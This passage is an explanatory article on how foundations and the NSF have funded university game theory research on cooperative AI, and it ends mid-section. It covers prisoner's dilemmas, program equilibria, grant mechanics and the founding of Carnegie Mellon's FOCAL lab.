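# Philanthropic Funding of University Game Theory Groups for Cooperative AI

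## Game theory groups, cooperative AI and how university research is paid for

Since about 2015, a small number of foundations have paid university researchers to study how artificial intelligence (AI) systems might cooperate with each other and with people, and how that cooperation might fail. Most of these foundations fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The researchers come largely from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on others' choices, and from two neighbouring subjects. Mechanism design is the design of rules, such as those of an auction, that lead self-interested participants to produce a desired outcome. Social choice is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, for instance by voting. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency for basic research, usually funds this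 work, so its grants are the natural comparison. Who received foundation money, and how much, is mostly public. The foundations' motives and the effects of their grants are much harder to document, and claims about them often rest on inference.

### One game, and the field around it

A game, in the mathematician's sense, has players, a set of options for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of options. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, two computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, describe one that happens to concern philanthropy. Two charitable funds each have a last $10,000 to give away. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, whichever of them spends it. Each values a dollar spent cleaning the streets of its own town at 3 units, and puts no value on the other town's streets. Multiplying out gives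 these payoffs, with Fund 1's first:

| | Fund 2 gives to the climate | Fund 2 cleans its own streets |
|---|---|---|
| Fund 1 gives to the climate | 40,000 and 40,000 | 20,000 and 50,000 |
| Fund 1 cleans its own streets | 50,000 and 20,000 | 30,000 and 30,000 |

If Fund 2 gives to the climate, Fund 1 gets 40,000 for doing the same and 50,000 for cleaning its streets. If Fund 2 cleans its streets instead, Fund 1 gets 20,000 for giving to the climate and 30,000 for cleaning. Either way, Fund 1 gets 10,000 more by cleaning. Fund 2's managers can reason the same way, so both funds clean their streets and get 30,000 each when they could have had 40,000. A game with payoffs in this order is a prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists call the jointly better option "cooperate" and the individually better one "defect". Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative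 Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) defines a Nash equilibrium as a choice of strategies such that no player can benefit by deviating alone.

Repeating the game can sustain cooperation. Suppose the funds face this choice every year, and each gives to the climate until the other defects, then cleans its own streets in every later year. A fund that defects gains 10,000 once and loses 10,000 in every later year. If next year's payoff counts for γ times this year's, the later losses are worth 10,000 × γ/(1 − γ) today, which exceeds the gain when γ is above one half. According to Conitzer and Oesterheld, this is many game theorists' standard explanation for why people cooperate in practice. They add that some games, such as nuclear war, happen only once.

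University groups in economics and computation, the field that joins game theory, mechanism design and social choice with algorithms, mostly work on topics other than cooperative AI, judging by their main conference. ACM SIGecom has sponsored the conference since 1999, and its *Call for Papers* for 2026 lists twenty-five topics. Auctions are a staple. In a Vickrey auction the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so no bidder gains by bidding less than the item is worth to them. ACM SIGecom's *EC 2026 Accepted Papers* (2026) includes a paper on running such auctions in rounds. Matching problems include managing waiting lists for donated organs, the subject of another accepted paper, and assigning siblings to daycare places, a subject in ACM SIGecom's *Main Technical Program*. Social choice includes the study of voting rules. Researchers in equilibrium computation study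 how quickly a computer can find the stable outcomes of a game. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, even for two players, and Conitzer helped to prove that finding the best equilibrium is harder still.

The groups apply this work to different areas. The University of Liverpool's Economics and Computation group studies traffic systems as well as markets, and the Harvard EconCS Group has expanded in recent years into political science and public health. The conference's topic list includes the economic aspects of large language models but not cooperation among AI systems, although a paper on that subject could be submitted under decision theory or equilibrium analysis.

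### What cooperative AI means

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), the founding text of cooperative AI, came out of a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Seven of its eight authors were then at the AI company DeepMind. They define the subject as AI research that tries to help individuals, both humans and machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They wanted a tight definition because they feared that the phrase would otherwise blur into "aligned" or "beneficial" AI. In their account, alignment research deals with "vertical" coordination, in which one human's wishes have priority and the machine should follow them. Cooperative AI takes each party's preferences as given and deals with "horizontal" coordination, in which the wishes of several parties all count, as with two self-driving cars that have different owners.

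Their examples of the four abilities that cooperation needs also come from traffic. A car needs understanding to judge whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it, and communication to warn the drivers behind it of debris on the road. It needs commitment when another driver will let it cut through a lane only if it promises not to stay there. Institutions, such as a well-set congestion charge, can make the whole population of drivers better off.

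Commitment is the ability closest to traditional game theory, as the example of the two charitable funds illustrates. Both funds already have the information they need, so more talk would change nothing. But suppose Fund 1 can bind itself to give to the climate if and only if Fund 2 does. Fund 2 then gets 40,000 if it gives to the climate and 30,000 if it doesn't, which removes the dilemma. An unconditional promise would fail because Fund 2 could take 50,000 and leave Fund 1 with 20,000.

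Dafoe and colleagues argued that machine learning had neglected situations where players share some interests. They sorted research papers on games by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" and counted citations. About 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research. They call the keyword sorting a rough proxy, and a simpler explanation could also account for the figures: games with one winner and one loser are easier to solve. Still, the overwhelming majority of the 144 distinct games with two players and two options each contain some common interest.

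In May 2021, Dafoe and five co-authors took the case to general scientific readers in a *Nature* commentary, *Cooperative AI* (2021). In the extract in The Living Library's *Cooperative AI*, they criticize the field for long treating a single machine in a non-social environment as the standard AI problem, and note that its headline results with several agents came mostly from backgammon, chess, Go and poker. They also believe that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, according to *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), an announcement from the University of Waterloo, which employs one of the co-authors. If they are right, research on cooperative intelligence needs dedicated funding.

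Some people who shared the goal doubted the method. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, thought that AI systems with better cooperative skills would be less likely to fall into conflict or failed bargains. The commentary favoured multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn together from rewards. Shah found that "plausible but not obvious", and could imagine that adjusting a large language model with human judgments would work better. Most AI agents in use today run on language models, which supports his doubt, but that doubt is about how to train the systems, not about the game theory.

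### Why funders turned to game theorists

Conitzer and Oesterheld construct a case in which game theory is still needed even though every AI system wants almost exactly what people want. Two AI agents each supply one part of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse part, and people care only about its quality. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus of 4 for supplying the lower quality, or 2 each if they tie.

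At 7 and 7, both agents get 9. If one drops to 6, it gets 6 + 4 = 10 and its partner gets 6. The partner's best reply is to drop to 5, which gives it 5 + 4 = 9. The undercutting continues until both supply quality 0, the only equilibrium, even though no agent's payoff is ever more than 4 from the human objective. Adding more quality levels can bring the alignment as close to perfect as one likes without changing this result. The game is artificial and does not indicate how often real systems would face such a bonus, but it proves that aligning each agent separately does not guarantee a good outcome for the group.

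Software also permits strategies that human players lack. Suppose each player in a prisoner's dilemma submits a program, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. If both players submit the same program, which cooperates with an identical program and defects against any other, both programs cooperate. Neither player can gain by switching to another program, because the opponent would then defect. This arrangement is fragile because two AI systems from different developers will never have identical code. In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a more robust program that cooperates with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does. Without the 1%, two such programs would simulate each other forever.

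A few theorists had studied programs of this sort since the 1980s, but the idea had little practical use for human players. Because people can copy, inspect and simulate AI agents, Conitzer and Oesterheld think the idea calls for new work on the foundations of game theory. They acknowledge that cooperation is sometimes unwelcome, as when the pricing algorithms of rival firms learn to keep prices high.

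### How a university group lives on grants

Research of this kind needs little equipment, and most of the money goes to people. A typical group has one professor, several doctoral students and perhaps a postdoc, a researcher with a recent doctorate on a short contract. The principal investigator, usually the professor, holds the grant and is responsible for the work. American universities often pay professors for nine months of the year, and a grant can cover their summer salary. It can also cover a teaching buy-out, which releases an academic or a doctoral student from teaching. Doctoral students in the United States commonly take five years or more to finish, longer than most grants last, so a professor has to overlap grants to keep a student funded.

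Direct costs are the expenses of the project itself. For example, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund* lists among its past awards a two-year grant from 2021 to Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who was working on how to design and evaluate bargaining agents. The grant covered some of Wellman's time, one graduate student, part of a senior research scientist's time, travel and computing. Indirect costs, or overhead, are the share that the university keeps for buildings and administration. Federal agencies generally pay overhead at a rate that each university negotiates with the government, and at large research universities that rate often exceeds half of the eligible direct costs. Private funders tend to set their own ceilings, and the CLR Fund's is 10% of direct costs.

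Money can also reach a professor as a gift. With a sponsored grant, the university signs an agreement that fixes a project, a budget and an end date, and the principal investigator reports on progress and usually needs the funder's consent for large changes. A donor who makes a gift may name a purpose, such as a professor's lab, but is promised no results, and universities usually take less overhead from gifts, or none. The professor can therefore change direction when a better problem comes along, but a donor with a mission has little control beyond choosing whom to fund and whether to give again.

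### The funders and their tests

Six funders account for most of the relevant grants, and NSF is the only public body among them. The other five are mission-driven, meaning they select work for its expected contribution to a stated goal and not for scientific merit alone.

| Funder | Founded | Earlier names or parent body | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | 1950 | None | Promote the progress of science and advance national health, prosperity and defence |
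| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | None | Steer powerful technologies towards benefiting life and away from extreme, large-scale risks |
| Open Philanthropy | 2011, inside the charity evaluator GiveWell | GiveWell Labs; since 2025 its name has been Coefficient Giving | Help others as much as possible with the money available |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 2019 | Center for Emerging Risk Research, then Polaris Ventures | Reduce existential risks from conflict and catastrophic misuse of AI; improve AI welfare |
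| Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) | 2021 | None | Support research that improves the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI, for the benefit of all |
| CLR Fund | First listed grant in 2018 | The Effective Altruism Foundation paid out all its grants until late 2021 and some of them until late 2024 | Reduce s-risks, particularly from advanced AI |

Three of the rows are connected. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) started with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* page lists the Center on Long-Term Risk, which runs the CLR Fund, among that funder's past recipients. Jesse Clifton, whose research agenda for the Center supplied the definition of Nash equilibrium above, is now a trustee of CAIF and a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures.

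An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. The idea overlaps with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects, but they differ because a populous universe could contain a great deal of suffering and an empty one would contain none. Threats connect s-risks to cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that the ability to commit to a good bargain is also the ability to commit to a coercive threat, and the Center on Long-Term Risk fears what powerful AI systems might do to each other, or to bystanders, when bargaining fails.

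Shah recounts an example from Clifton's work in which one player proposes a split of $10 and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. An observer who sees a player reject every offer below $4 in repeated games cannot tell, however many rounds they watch, whether the player is building a reputation or has committed never to accept less. An observer who assumes the player is building a reputation, and so offers $1 in a game the two will play only once, gets nothing if that assumption is wrong.

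Several of these funders consider importance, neglectedness and tractability when choosing projects. Open Philanthropy has used the three criteria to pick whole fields. The Cooperative AI Foundation applies them to research by asking whether an area is likely to contribute to the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI, whether the work would happen anyway, and whether progress is feasible. Its staff note that academics would recognise the tractability test but read the other two differently. A result can be important within its field and still do little to make AI systems more cooperative. Several groups working to prove the same theorem may excite their colleagues, but the foundation sees this as a reason to spend elsewhere, because someone will prove the theorem without its money. Managers of the CLR Fund argued similarly for a 2018 grant on how AI systems might influence each other without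 causal contact, calling the area neglected because only a handful of people had done scholarly work on it.

Conitzer and Oesterheld end their agenda with the same three claims, that the work is important, little studied and tractable. Directly below, they thank CAIF and Polaris Ventures for support. This is weak evidence that a funder influenced them, since anyone recruiting colleagues to a new subject would want to make the same claims.

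## What the National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy paid for

NSF supports 78% of the basic computer science research that the US government funds at universities, according to the Computing Research Association's budget analysis *NSF FY2025 Request* (2024). Groups in economics and computation therefore ordinarily fund their students through NSF grants, and foundation money is an extra. Open Philanthropy's published grants mostly went to other kinds of research, although it has funded work on AI risk since 2015 and has given money to some of these groups' universities.

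### From solicitation to final report

NSF first publishes a solicitation, a call that defines what it will pay for. Its current call for core computer science, *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe)* (2025), covers eleven programmes. A professor who wants to study voting rules has to name the most relevant programme in the proposal's title. NSF accepts proposals at any time but recommends two target dates a year, and a researcher can take part in at most two proposals in any twelve months.

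The later steps are much the same across the agency. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the call for a programme that Open Philanthropy helped to fund, describes them in detail. The applicant describes the project in at most 15 pages and adds a budget and a data management plan, and the university then submits the package. NSF forbids universities to volunteer their own money, so a rich university cannot improve its chances by offering to match the grant.

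An NSF programme officer, who is a scientist, engineer or educator, reads the proposal and usually recruits three to ten outside experts to review it, either separately or as a panel. Applicants may suggest reviewers and name people they would rather avoid. Many reviewers also apply for grants themselves. Conitzer's curriculum vitae, for instance, lists both service on NSF panels and a 2010 NSF award for early-career faculty.

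NSF reviewers judge each proposal on its intellectual merit, meaning its potential to advance knowledge, and its broader impacts, meaning its potential to benefit society. A proposal must meet both criteria. In 2014, Ariel Procaccia won an award at Carnegie Mellon for combining social choice with AI. According to Grantome, a website that republishes federal grant records, the project's scientific aims included new models of voting when preferences keep changing. Its broader impacts were a voting website for the public, a book and a workshop.

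The Cooperative AI Foundation would mark a proposal down if other groups were already working on the same problem, but NSF's reviewers have no reason to, because neither of their criteria covers neglectedness.

The programme officer considers the reviews and recommends an award or a rejection to a division director. NSF tries to give applicants an answer within six months. Only a grants officer can commit the agency's money, so a professor who hires a student before the officer makes the award does so at their own risk. All applicants receive the full reviews without the reviewers' names.

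The principal investigator files a report each year, at least 90 days before the current budget period ends, and a final report and public summary within 120 days after the grant expires. If a report is missing, NSF delays the investigator's further instalments and pending proposals. The terms give theorists considerable freedom, but they remain accountable for the activities promised in their proposals.

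### What a grant is worth, and the odds of winning one

Future CoRe awards can reach $1 million over four years. NSF says a typical project costs $150,000 to $250,000 a year for three or four years, and it discourages requests for more than $300,000 in a single year. It expects to make 400 to 600 awards a year from a budget of $280 million, an average of $467,000 to $700,000 each.

Overhead comes out of that sum. If a university charges 55% on all direct costs, a grant of $200,000 a year leaves about $129,000 for research. Under the CLR Fund's 10% ceiling, the same grant would leave about $182,000. A foundation's dollar can therefore pay for around 40% more student and staff time than a federal one, although the exact gain depends on which costs the university exempts from overhead.

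In its budget request for fiscal year 2026, NSF defined the funding rate as the number of awards divided by the number of proposals reviewed competitively. In fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, NSF made 8,377 awards from 43,532 proposals, or 19%, according to Monmouth University's newsletter *The National Science Foundation*. That rate covers every science, and the rate for computing may differ. At 19%, a professor who submits two proposals in a year has about a 34% chance of winning at least one award, if the two decisions are independent.

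### Where game theory fitted in

NSF once had a programme for economics and computation. In 2010 its computing and social science directorates jointly issued *Interface between Computer Science and Economics & Social Science (ICES)* and expected to make 20 to 30 awards. None of the eleven current core programmes is reserved for the field, but theorists can apply to Algorithmic Foundations, which supports work on algorithms and computational complexity, or to Robust Intelligence, which supports AI research.

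The table lists five examples of what NSF funded. Its sources are Grantome, Duke University's *New Directions in Computational Social Choice and Mechanism Design*, and the Washington University in St. Louis announcement *Artificial intelligence takes on complex strategic interactions*.

| Researcher and university | Dates | Amount | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Wellman, Michigan | 2005–2008 | $309,999 | Strategic reasoning in complicated markets |
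| Tim Roughgarden, Stanford | 2010–2015 | $500,000 | Inefficient equilibria, auction design and the limits of computation |
| Ariel Procaccia, Carnegie Mellon | 2014–2020 | $548,308 | Joining social choice with AI |
| Vincent Conitzer, Duke | 2015–2019 | At most $500,000, the limit for a "small" project | Computational social choice and mechanism design |
| Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, Washington University | From 2023 | $400,000 | Computing equilibria in complex games |

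According to Grantome, the Michigan project promised practical results for government auctions of radio spectrum, the matching of new doctors to hospitals, and energy markets. The rationale was that better strategic analysis leads to better rules for sharing out resources.

Roughgarden's award had a more abstract aim that was closer to cooperative AI. According to Grantome, its initial goals were to find general guarantees on how inefficient equilibria can be. In the example of the two charitable funds, the equilibrium gives the funds 60,000 between them, while the best outcome gives them 80,000, or four thirds as much. A guarantee of the kind Roughgarden wanted would be a proof that this ratio never exceeds some number in a whole class of games, such as all routing problems on road networks. That work measures how much players lose by failing to cooperate, although the players could be drivers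 or firms as easily as AI systems.

One part of Procaccia's project concerned people who lie to a learning algorithm. Suppose an algorithm sets one price for a chain of shops from three managers' suggestions of $10, $12 and $20. If it takes the average, the price is $14, and the manager who wants $20 can get it by claiming to want $38. If it takes the median, the price is $12, and that manager can't raise it by exaggerating. Procaccia wanted to design more general learning methods that resist manipulation in the same way.

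NSF also funded the next generation of researchers. Vorobeychik had been Wellman's doctoral student, and Lirong Xia finished his doctorate on voting theory with Conitzer at Duke in 2011. Xia became a professor at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, where NSF provided $621,874 for *Transparent Fair Division of Indivisible Items*. Fair division is hard when the items cannot be split. If two heirs both want one house, whoever misses out will envy the other, so theorists look for weaker standards of fairness that an algorithm can always meet.

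These awards paid for much of the theory that cooperative AI now uses, but the researchers did not propose their projects as work on cooperation among advanced AI systems. Applicants did not have to convince NSF's reviewers that a result about auctions would matter to such systems.

### Fewer new grants since 2025

NSF committed about $8.17 billion in fiscal year 2025, roughly the same as in 2024, but the number of new research grants fell from 11,000 to about 8,800. Briefly's *Total NSF, NIH Funding Didn't Plunge in Fiscal 2025* reports these figures from an analysis by the magazine *Science*. That grant count is somewhat higher than Monmouth University's, presumably because the two cover different kinds of awards.

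The explanation is that NSF commits the whole sum of a standard grant at the start but pays a continuing grant in instalments from successive budgets. A four-year grant of $800,000 takes $800,000 from this year's budget if it is standard and perhaps $200,000 if it is continuing. In 2025 NSF cut the number of new continuing grants from 2,600 to 1,100 and paid some later instalments of existing grants early. An anonymous NSF employee told *Science* that the agency wanted fewer future obligations in case the Trump administration's proposed budget cut took effect. The change protects researchers who already hold grants but leaves less money for new applicants.

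The proposed cut for fiscal year 2026 was steep. In a newsletter that year, NSF's computing directorate told junior faculty to apply for early-career awards anyway if they had a strong idea ready. Congress rejected the cut and in January 2026 passed a budget that kept NSF's funding close to its earlier level.

NSF's Future CoRe competition merged the old "small" and "medium" projects into a single class and dropped the requirement for plans on collaboration and on broadening participation in computing. NSF has archived *Core Programs, Large Projects*, a separate call that had planned submission windows for September 2025 and September 2027. In late 2025 NSF lowered the minimum number of outside reviewers to two. Monmouth University's grant advisers expect this to favour clear proposals that fit the programme over speculative ones, since with fewer reviewers it is less likely that someone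 will defend an unusual idea.

NSF does not report separate figures for economics and computation, so the effect on game theorists has to be inferred. If their new awards fell at the same rate as the agency's, they lost about one in five. Merging the project classes probably matters less to them, because a theory group with a few students rarely needs more than the new ceiling. In a letter to computer scientists, NSF (2026) promised large investments in AI, quantum information science and biotechnology, which gives theorists some reason to present work on games as work on AI. Awards have not stopped, however. GrantEngine, a website that copies NSF abstracts, lists an award of up to $228,000 for research on learning and equilibrium computation that runs until December 2029.

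### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In February 2023, NSF launched the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Open Philanthropy's money. The programme was to spend $20 million over two fiscal years. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF towards this, and NSF presumably supplied the rest.

A learning-enabled system, such as a self-driving car, is any system with a component that learned its behaviour from data. Applicants could ask for up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5 million over four years if they included experiments on a real system. They had to write four sections in addition to the usual ones, and NSF returned without review any proposal that was missing one of the four.

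A team might want a learned controller to run part of a power grid. Under "Components" the team would describe the controller and explain why it suits the grid. Under "Rationale" it would define safety precisely, for instance by promising that the voltage stays within certain limits except with some tiny probability. Under "Safety Plan" it would state the assumptions behind that promise, such as a range of weather and demand, and give a method for checking the promise. Under "Validation" it would explain how simulations or prototypes could test the method.

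NSF ran the reviews and chose the winners. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe, could read the proposals, anonymous reviews and panel summaries, and received the annual and final reports. Their employees could not join any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. Any influence on the research would have had to come earlier, through the wording of the call. Some of that wording matches concerns about advanced AI, such as the risk that a system competently pursues an objective nobody intended or the need to reverse-engineer a model's internal logic, though NSF's own computer scientists could have chosen the same words.

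The first round of awards gave $10.9 million to eleven projects, about $1 million each. As NSF describes them, they dealt with subjects such as reinforcement learning, self-driving cars, home robots and the safety of text generators. None is recognisably a game theory project. The closest is a study of power systems by Virginia Tech and the University of California, Berkeley, which was to explore "systems for cooperative decision-making" as part of its work.

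The requirements make this unsurprising. A game theorist who studies bargaining between two companies' AI agents has no single system whose end-to-end safety could be guaranteed. Each agent might meet its own specification perfectly while the outcome was bad for both, as in Conitzer and Oesterheld's example of two agents that undercut each other's quality. The call also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which ruled out game theorists' long-running work on how to place scarce guards when an attacker can study the defender's habits.

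About $9 million of the planned money remained for the round that closed in January 2024, so an award to a game theorist remains possible. GrantEngine lists an award of up to $400,000 from the partnership, with an abstract about tests on miniature self-driving cars.

### Open Philanthropy's own university grants

Three of Open Philanthropy's grants, totaling almost $1.5 million, went to Carnegie Mellon, where Conitzer now leads the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL). The table lists them alongside grants to two other universities.

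| University | Lead researchers | Subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | Zico Kolter | Adversarial robustness | $330,000 over three years |
| Carnegie Mellon | Virginia Smith and Steven Wu | Robust unlearning | $584,108 over two years |
| Carnegie Mellon | Graham Neubig | A benchmark, or standard test, for large language models | $547,452 |
| Cornell | Lionel Levine | AI alignment and safety | $342,645 |
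| Yale | An associate professor's project | How persuasive large language models are | $596,200 over two years |

The grant to Kolter that Good Ventures lists is for adversarial robustness, a model's ability to give correct answers when someone has tampered with its input. Training for it is a game between an attacker, who picks a small change δ to an input x to make the model's error L(w, x + δ) as large as possible, and a trainer, who picks the model's parameters w to make that worst error as small as possible. One side's gain is the other's loss, so they have no reason to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues thought machine learning had already overemphasised this kind of pure conflict.

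The other two grants are further from game theory. Robust unlearning means removing particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model so that nobody can easily bring them back. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Mellon University — Robust AI Unlearning Techniques* dates the award for this work to May 2025 and attributes it to an open request for proposals on technical AI safety. Open Philanthropy listed the grant for Neubig's benchmark among those related to an award to Georgetown University. A similar Open Philanthropy list includes the grants to Levine, a mathematician, and to the Yale project, along with smaller grants to the University of Minnesota and the University of California, Santa Barbara.

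There is no sign of an Open Philanthropy grant to FOCAL or to any university group for economics and computation as such. Open Philanthropy has not explained why, but there are at least two plausible reasons. Its technical AI safety staff concentrated on current language models and spent about $25 million in 2024 on testing what AI agents built on them can do. Open Philanthropy also looks for neglected work, so it has less reason to support cooperative AI now that Macroscopic Ventures does.

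### The Berkeley centre and its game theorists

Open Philanthropy's largest grants in this area went to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which includes some game theorists. In 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to establish the centre under Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook. The seven other principal investigators and collaborators included Wellman and Joseph Halpern, a Cornell computer scientist who works on game theory and on reasoning about what others know.

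The published account of the grant does not include a breakdown of the sum among them. Wellman and Halpern worked at other universities, so some of the money may have paid for their students, but it is equally possible that they served mainly as advisers.

Open Philanthropy's staff wanted an academic home for AI safety that would make the subject easier to enter and more respectable. They also thought Russell was more focused on the risks that worried them than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority. Game theory had little to do with their reasons. They had discussed funding Russell's work with him several times. They forecast a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with one or more of their technical advisers.

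Russell had also applied for an NSF grant of roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for NSF's decision, which was months away, because competition for the grant was severe. Russell also had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, but Open Philanthropy understood that most of his existing funding was already committed.

The centre planned to study what people value and how a machine could learn it. One method was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Russell and colleagues modelled this as a game between a person and a robot that share a payoff, which only the person knows. In Dafoe and colleagues' terms, this is mostly vertical coordination, since the person's wishes have priority.

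In 2019 the centre received $200,000 for graduate students and postdocs, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. A renewal in January 2021 provided $11,955,246 over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. That is about $2.4 million a year, roughly ten times the upper end of a typical NSF computing project. With the centre's earlier grant, the total is about $17.7 million. Open Philanthropy also recommended $705,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports the centre, partly to pay for machine learning researchers the nonprofit had hired.

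Some of the centre's people worked on games among several agents. In 2022, Conitzer published a paper with Russell, Oesterheld and two others that proves a result about Nash equilibria in teams whose members all follow the same strategy. The paper is evidence that Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon researchers collaborated, but not that Open Philanthropy funded Conitzer's lab.

Open Philanthropy also supported doctoral students in AI directly through fellowships. Its 2018 fellows included Noam Brown, a Carnegie Mellon student who built poker-playing programs with Tuomas Sandholm, the game theorist who had also supervised Conitzer's doctorate. Brown's fellowship was not a grant to the lab. Other students of game theory may have held fellowships too.

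A private donor could have funded a game theory group on Open Philanthropy's advice without the grant appearing in the organization's grants database. The database generally leaves out grants that staff recommend to donors other than Good Ventures, and those donors provided about 15% of the money that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025), the head of Open Philanthropy, warned that the database gave an "increasingly inaccurate picture" of the organization's work and was considering whether to retire it.

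## How philanthropic money founded a lab at Carnegie Mellon

Macroscopic Ventures and the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) together gave Carnegie Mellon $3.5 million to set up the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) under Vincent Conitzer, then a professor at Duke University. CAIF had itself been started with Macroscopic's money a few months earlier. Open Philanthropy apparently never funded a university game theory lab as such.

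### The money came before the director

Macroscopic Ventures, then called the Center for Emerging Risk Research, committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) in early May 2021. That September, the Center committed $3 million to Carnegie Mellon for the new lab, according to EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*. CAIF lists its own $500,000 grant as running from 2021 to 2025. The $3 million commitment has no published end date.

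Conitzer arrived about a year later. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall* (February 2022), he would leave Duke that autumn for a post in the Computer Science Department, where he had earned his master's degree and doctorate. His doctoral supervisor, Tuomas Sandholm, still worked there. Neither the university nor the funders said in their announcements whether the gifts had helped persuade him. A donor would hardly commit $3 million to Carnegie Mellon for a lab under a Duke professor without expecting him to move, so the parties probably settled the job and the money at around the same time. He might still have moved without the gifts.

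The same donor was probably behind both gifts, so they may not reflect the independent judgment of two funders. Conitzer also has a formal tie to the smaller funder, CAIF. His Carnegie Mellon University profile page, *Vincent Conitzer*, lists him as an adviser to it but gives no starting date.

Conitzer did not have to compete for money from the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) as an NSF applicant would. When CAIF announced FOCAL as its first major grant, it said it could not yet take applications, except perhaps for small and urgent requests. It is common enough for a new foundation to choose its first large recipient before it has a public application process. Conitzer was also an obvious choice, since Duke had promoted him straight from assistant to full professor in 2011, making him its youngest full professor at the time.

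The organizations described the purpose of the money in different ways. Carnegie Mellon wrote about AI systems that might come into conflict with each other or with the people they serve, and gave self-driving cars and organ donation as examples. Macroscopic Ventures wanted cooperative intelligence to be an important part of AI systems as AI's role in society grew. Only CAIF's later entry in its list of grants mentions catastrophe, describing the lab's research as a way to understand how to avoid "catastrophic cooperation failure between AI systems". The descriptions may differ only because a university's news page and a charity's account of its spending have different readers.

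### What a founding grant pays for

CAIF started with the people rather than deriving a budget from a research problem, as an NSF applicant does, so nobody had to decide in advance which theorem a new postdoc would try to prove. Its announcement gave the lab's goal in one sentence, then advertised a postdoc position and listed where prospective doctoral students could apply.

Conitzer remarked in 2022 that there were not yet many situations in which independent AI systems interact, but that he expected a lot more. A researcher who believes this has trouble writing a conventional proposal, because the systems they would study don't exist yet. A founding grant lets the group hire first and choose its problems as they appear.

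A gift with no fixed project, if it is large enough, also lets a professor promise a student funding for a whole doctorate at the start. A professor who relies on project grants has to overlap them to fund one student to the end, and the next grant may be for something else.

A founding grant also pays for things that are harder to price. CAIF lists workshops, an online seminar series and visitor programmes among the lab's activities. NSF can fund events too, as it did with the workshop in Ariel Procaccia's social choice project, but these usually end with the project, whereas a lab can invite the same people back for years.

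The lab's name has also put the phrase "cooperative AI" in the press. Carnegie Mellon's profile of Conitzer collects his press appearances, and several outlets introduce him as the director of FOCAL, including *Rolling Stone* in an article about misbehaving chatbots and another outlet in an article about Meta's plans for AI. Neither article had much to do with game theory. Conitzer was already well known, so journalists would probably have called him without the lab, but they would have had no reason to mention cooperative AI.

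Carnegie Mellon also contributes to the lab. It describes the gifts as support for Conitzer's work with FOCAL, and nothing suggests that they pay his regular salary. Students apply to the Computer Science Department, not the lab, so the donors have no say in admissions. If the gifts run out, the department will still employ Conitzer. The postdocs are most at risk because they depend on short contracts and have no other claim on the university.

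The sum was large for this field. It equals at least seven awards the size of the one NSF gave Conitzer at Duke in 2015. At the 2025 success rate of 19%, a professor would need to submit about 37 proposals to win seven awards, which would take more than eighteen years at two a year, though Conitzer's own success rate is presumably higher. Other donors have started or supported groups with less. In the first half of 2021, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants on behalf of the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and a few others, listed $1 million of general support for David Krueger's machine learning group at Cambridge. In 2024 it listed $480,000 for a lab on machine intelligence and normative theory at the Australian National University. Open Philanthropy's first grant to Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley was larger, at $5.6 million, but the centre had several principal investigators.

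Conitzer describes FOCAL's research directions in the Future of Life Institute's *Vincent Conitzer*. They include open-source game theory, which studies players that can read each other's code; the design of preferences and beliefs for AI agents; and self-locating belief, the question of what an agent should think when it cannot tell which of several identical copies it is.

### How many researchers $3.5 million buys

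The lab has no public budget, so the estimate below is rough. It uses Carnegie Mellon's own rates for overhead and staff benefits, but the stipend, tuition and salary are assumptions.

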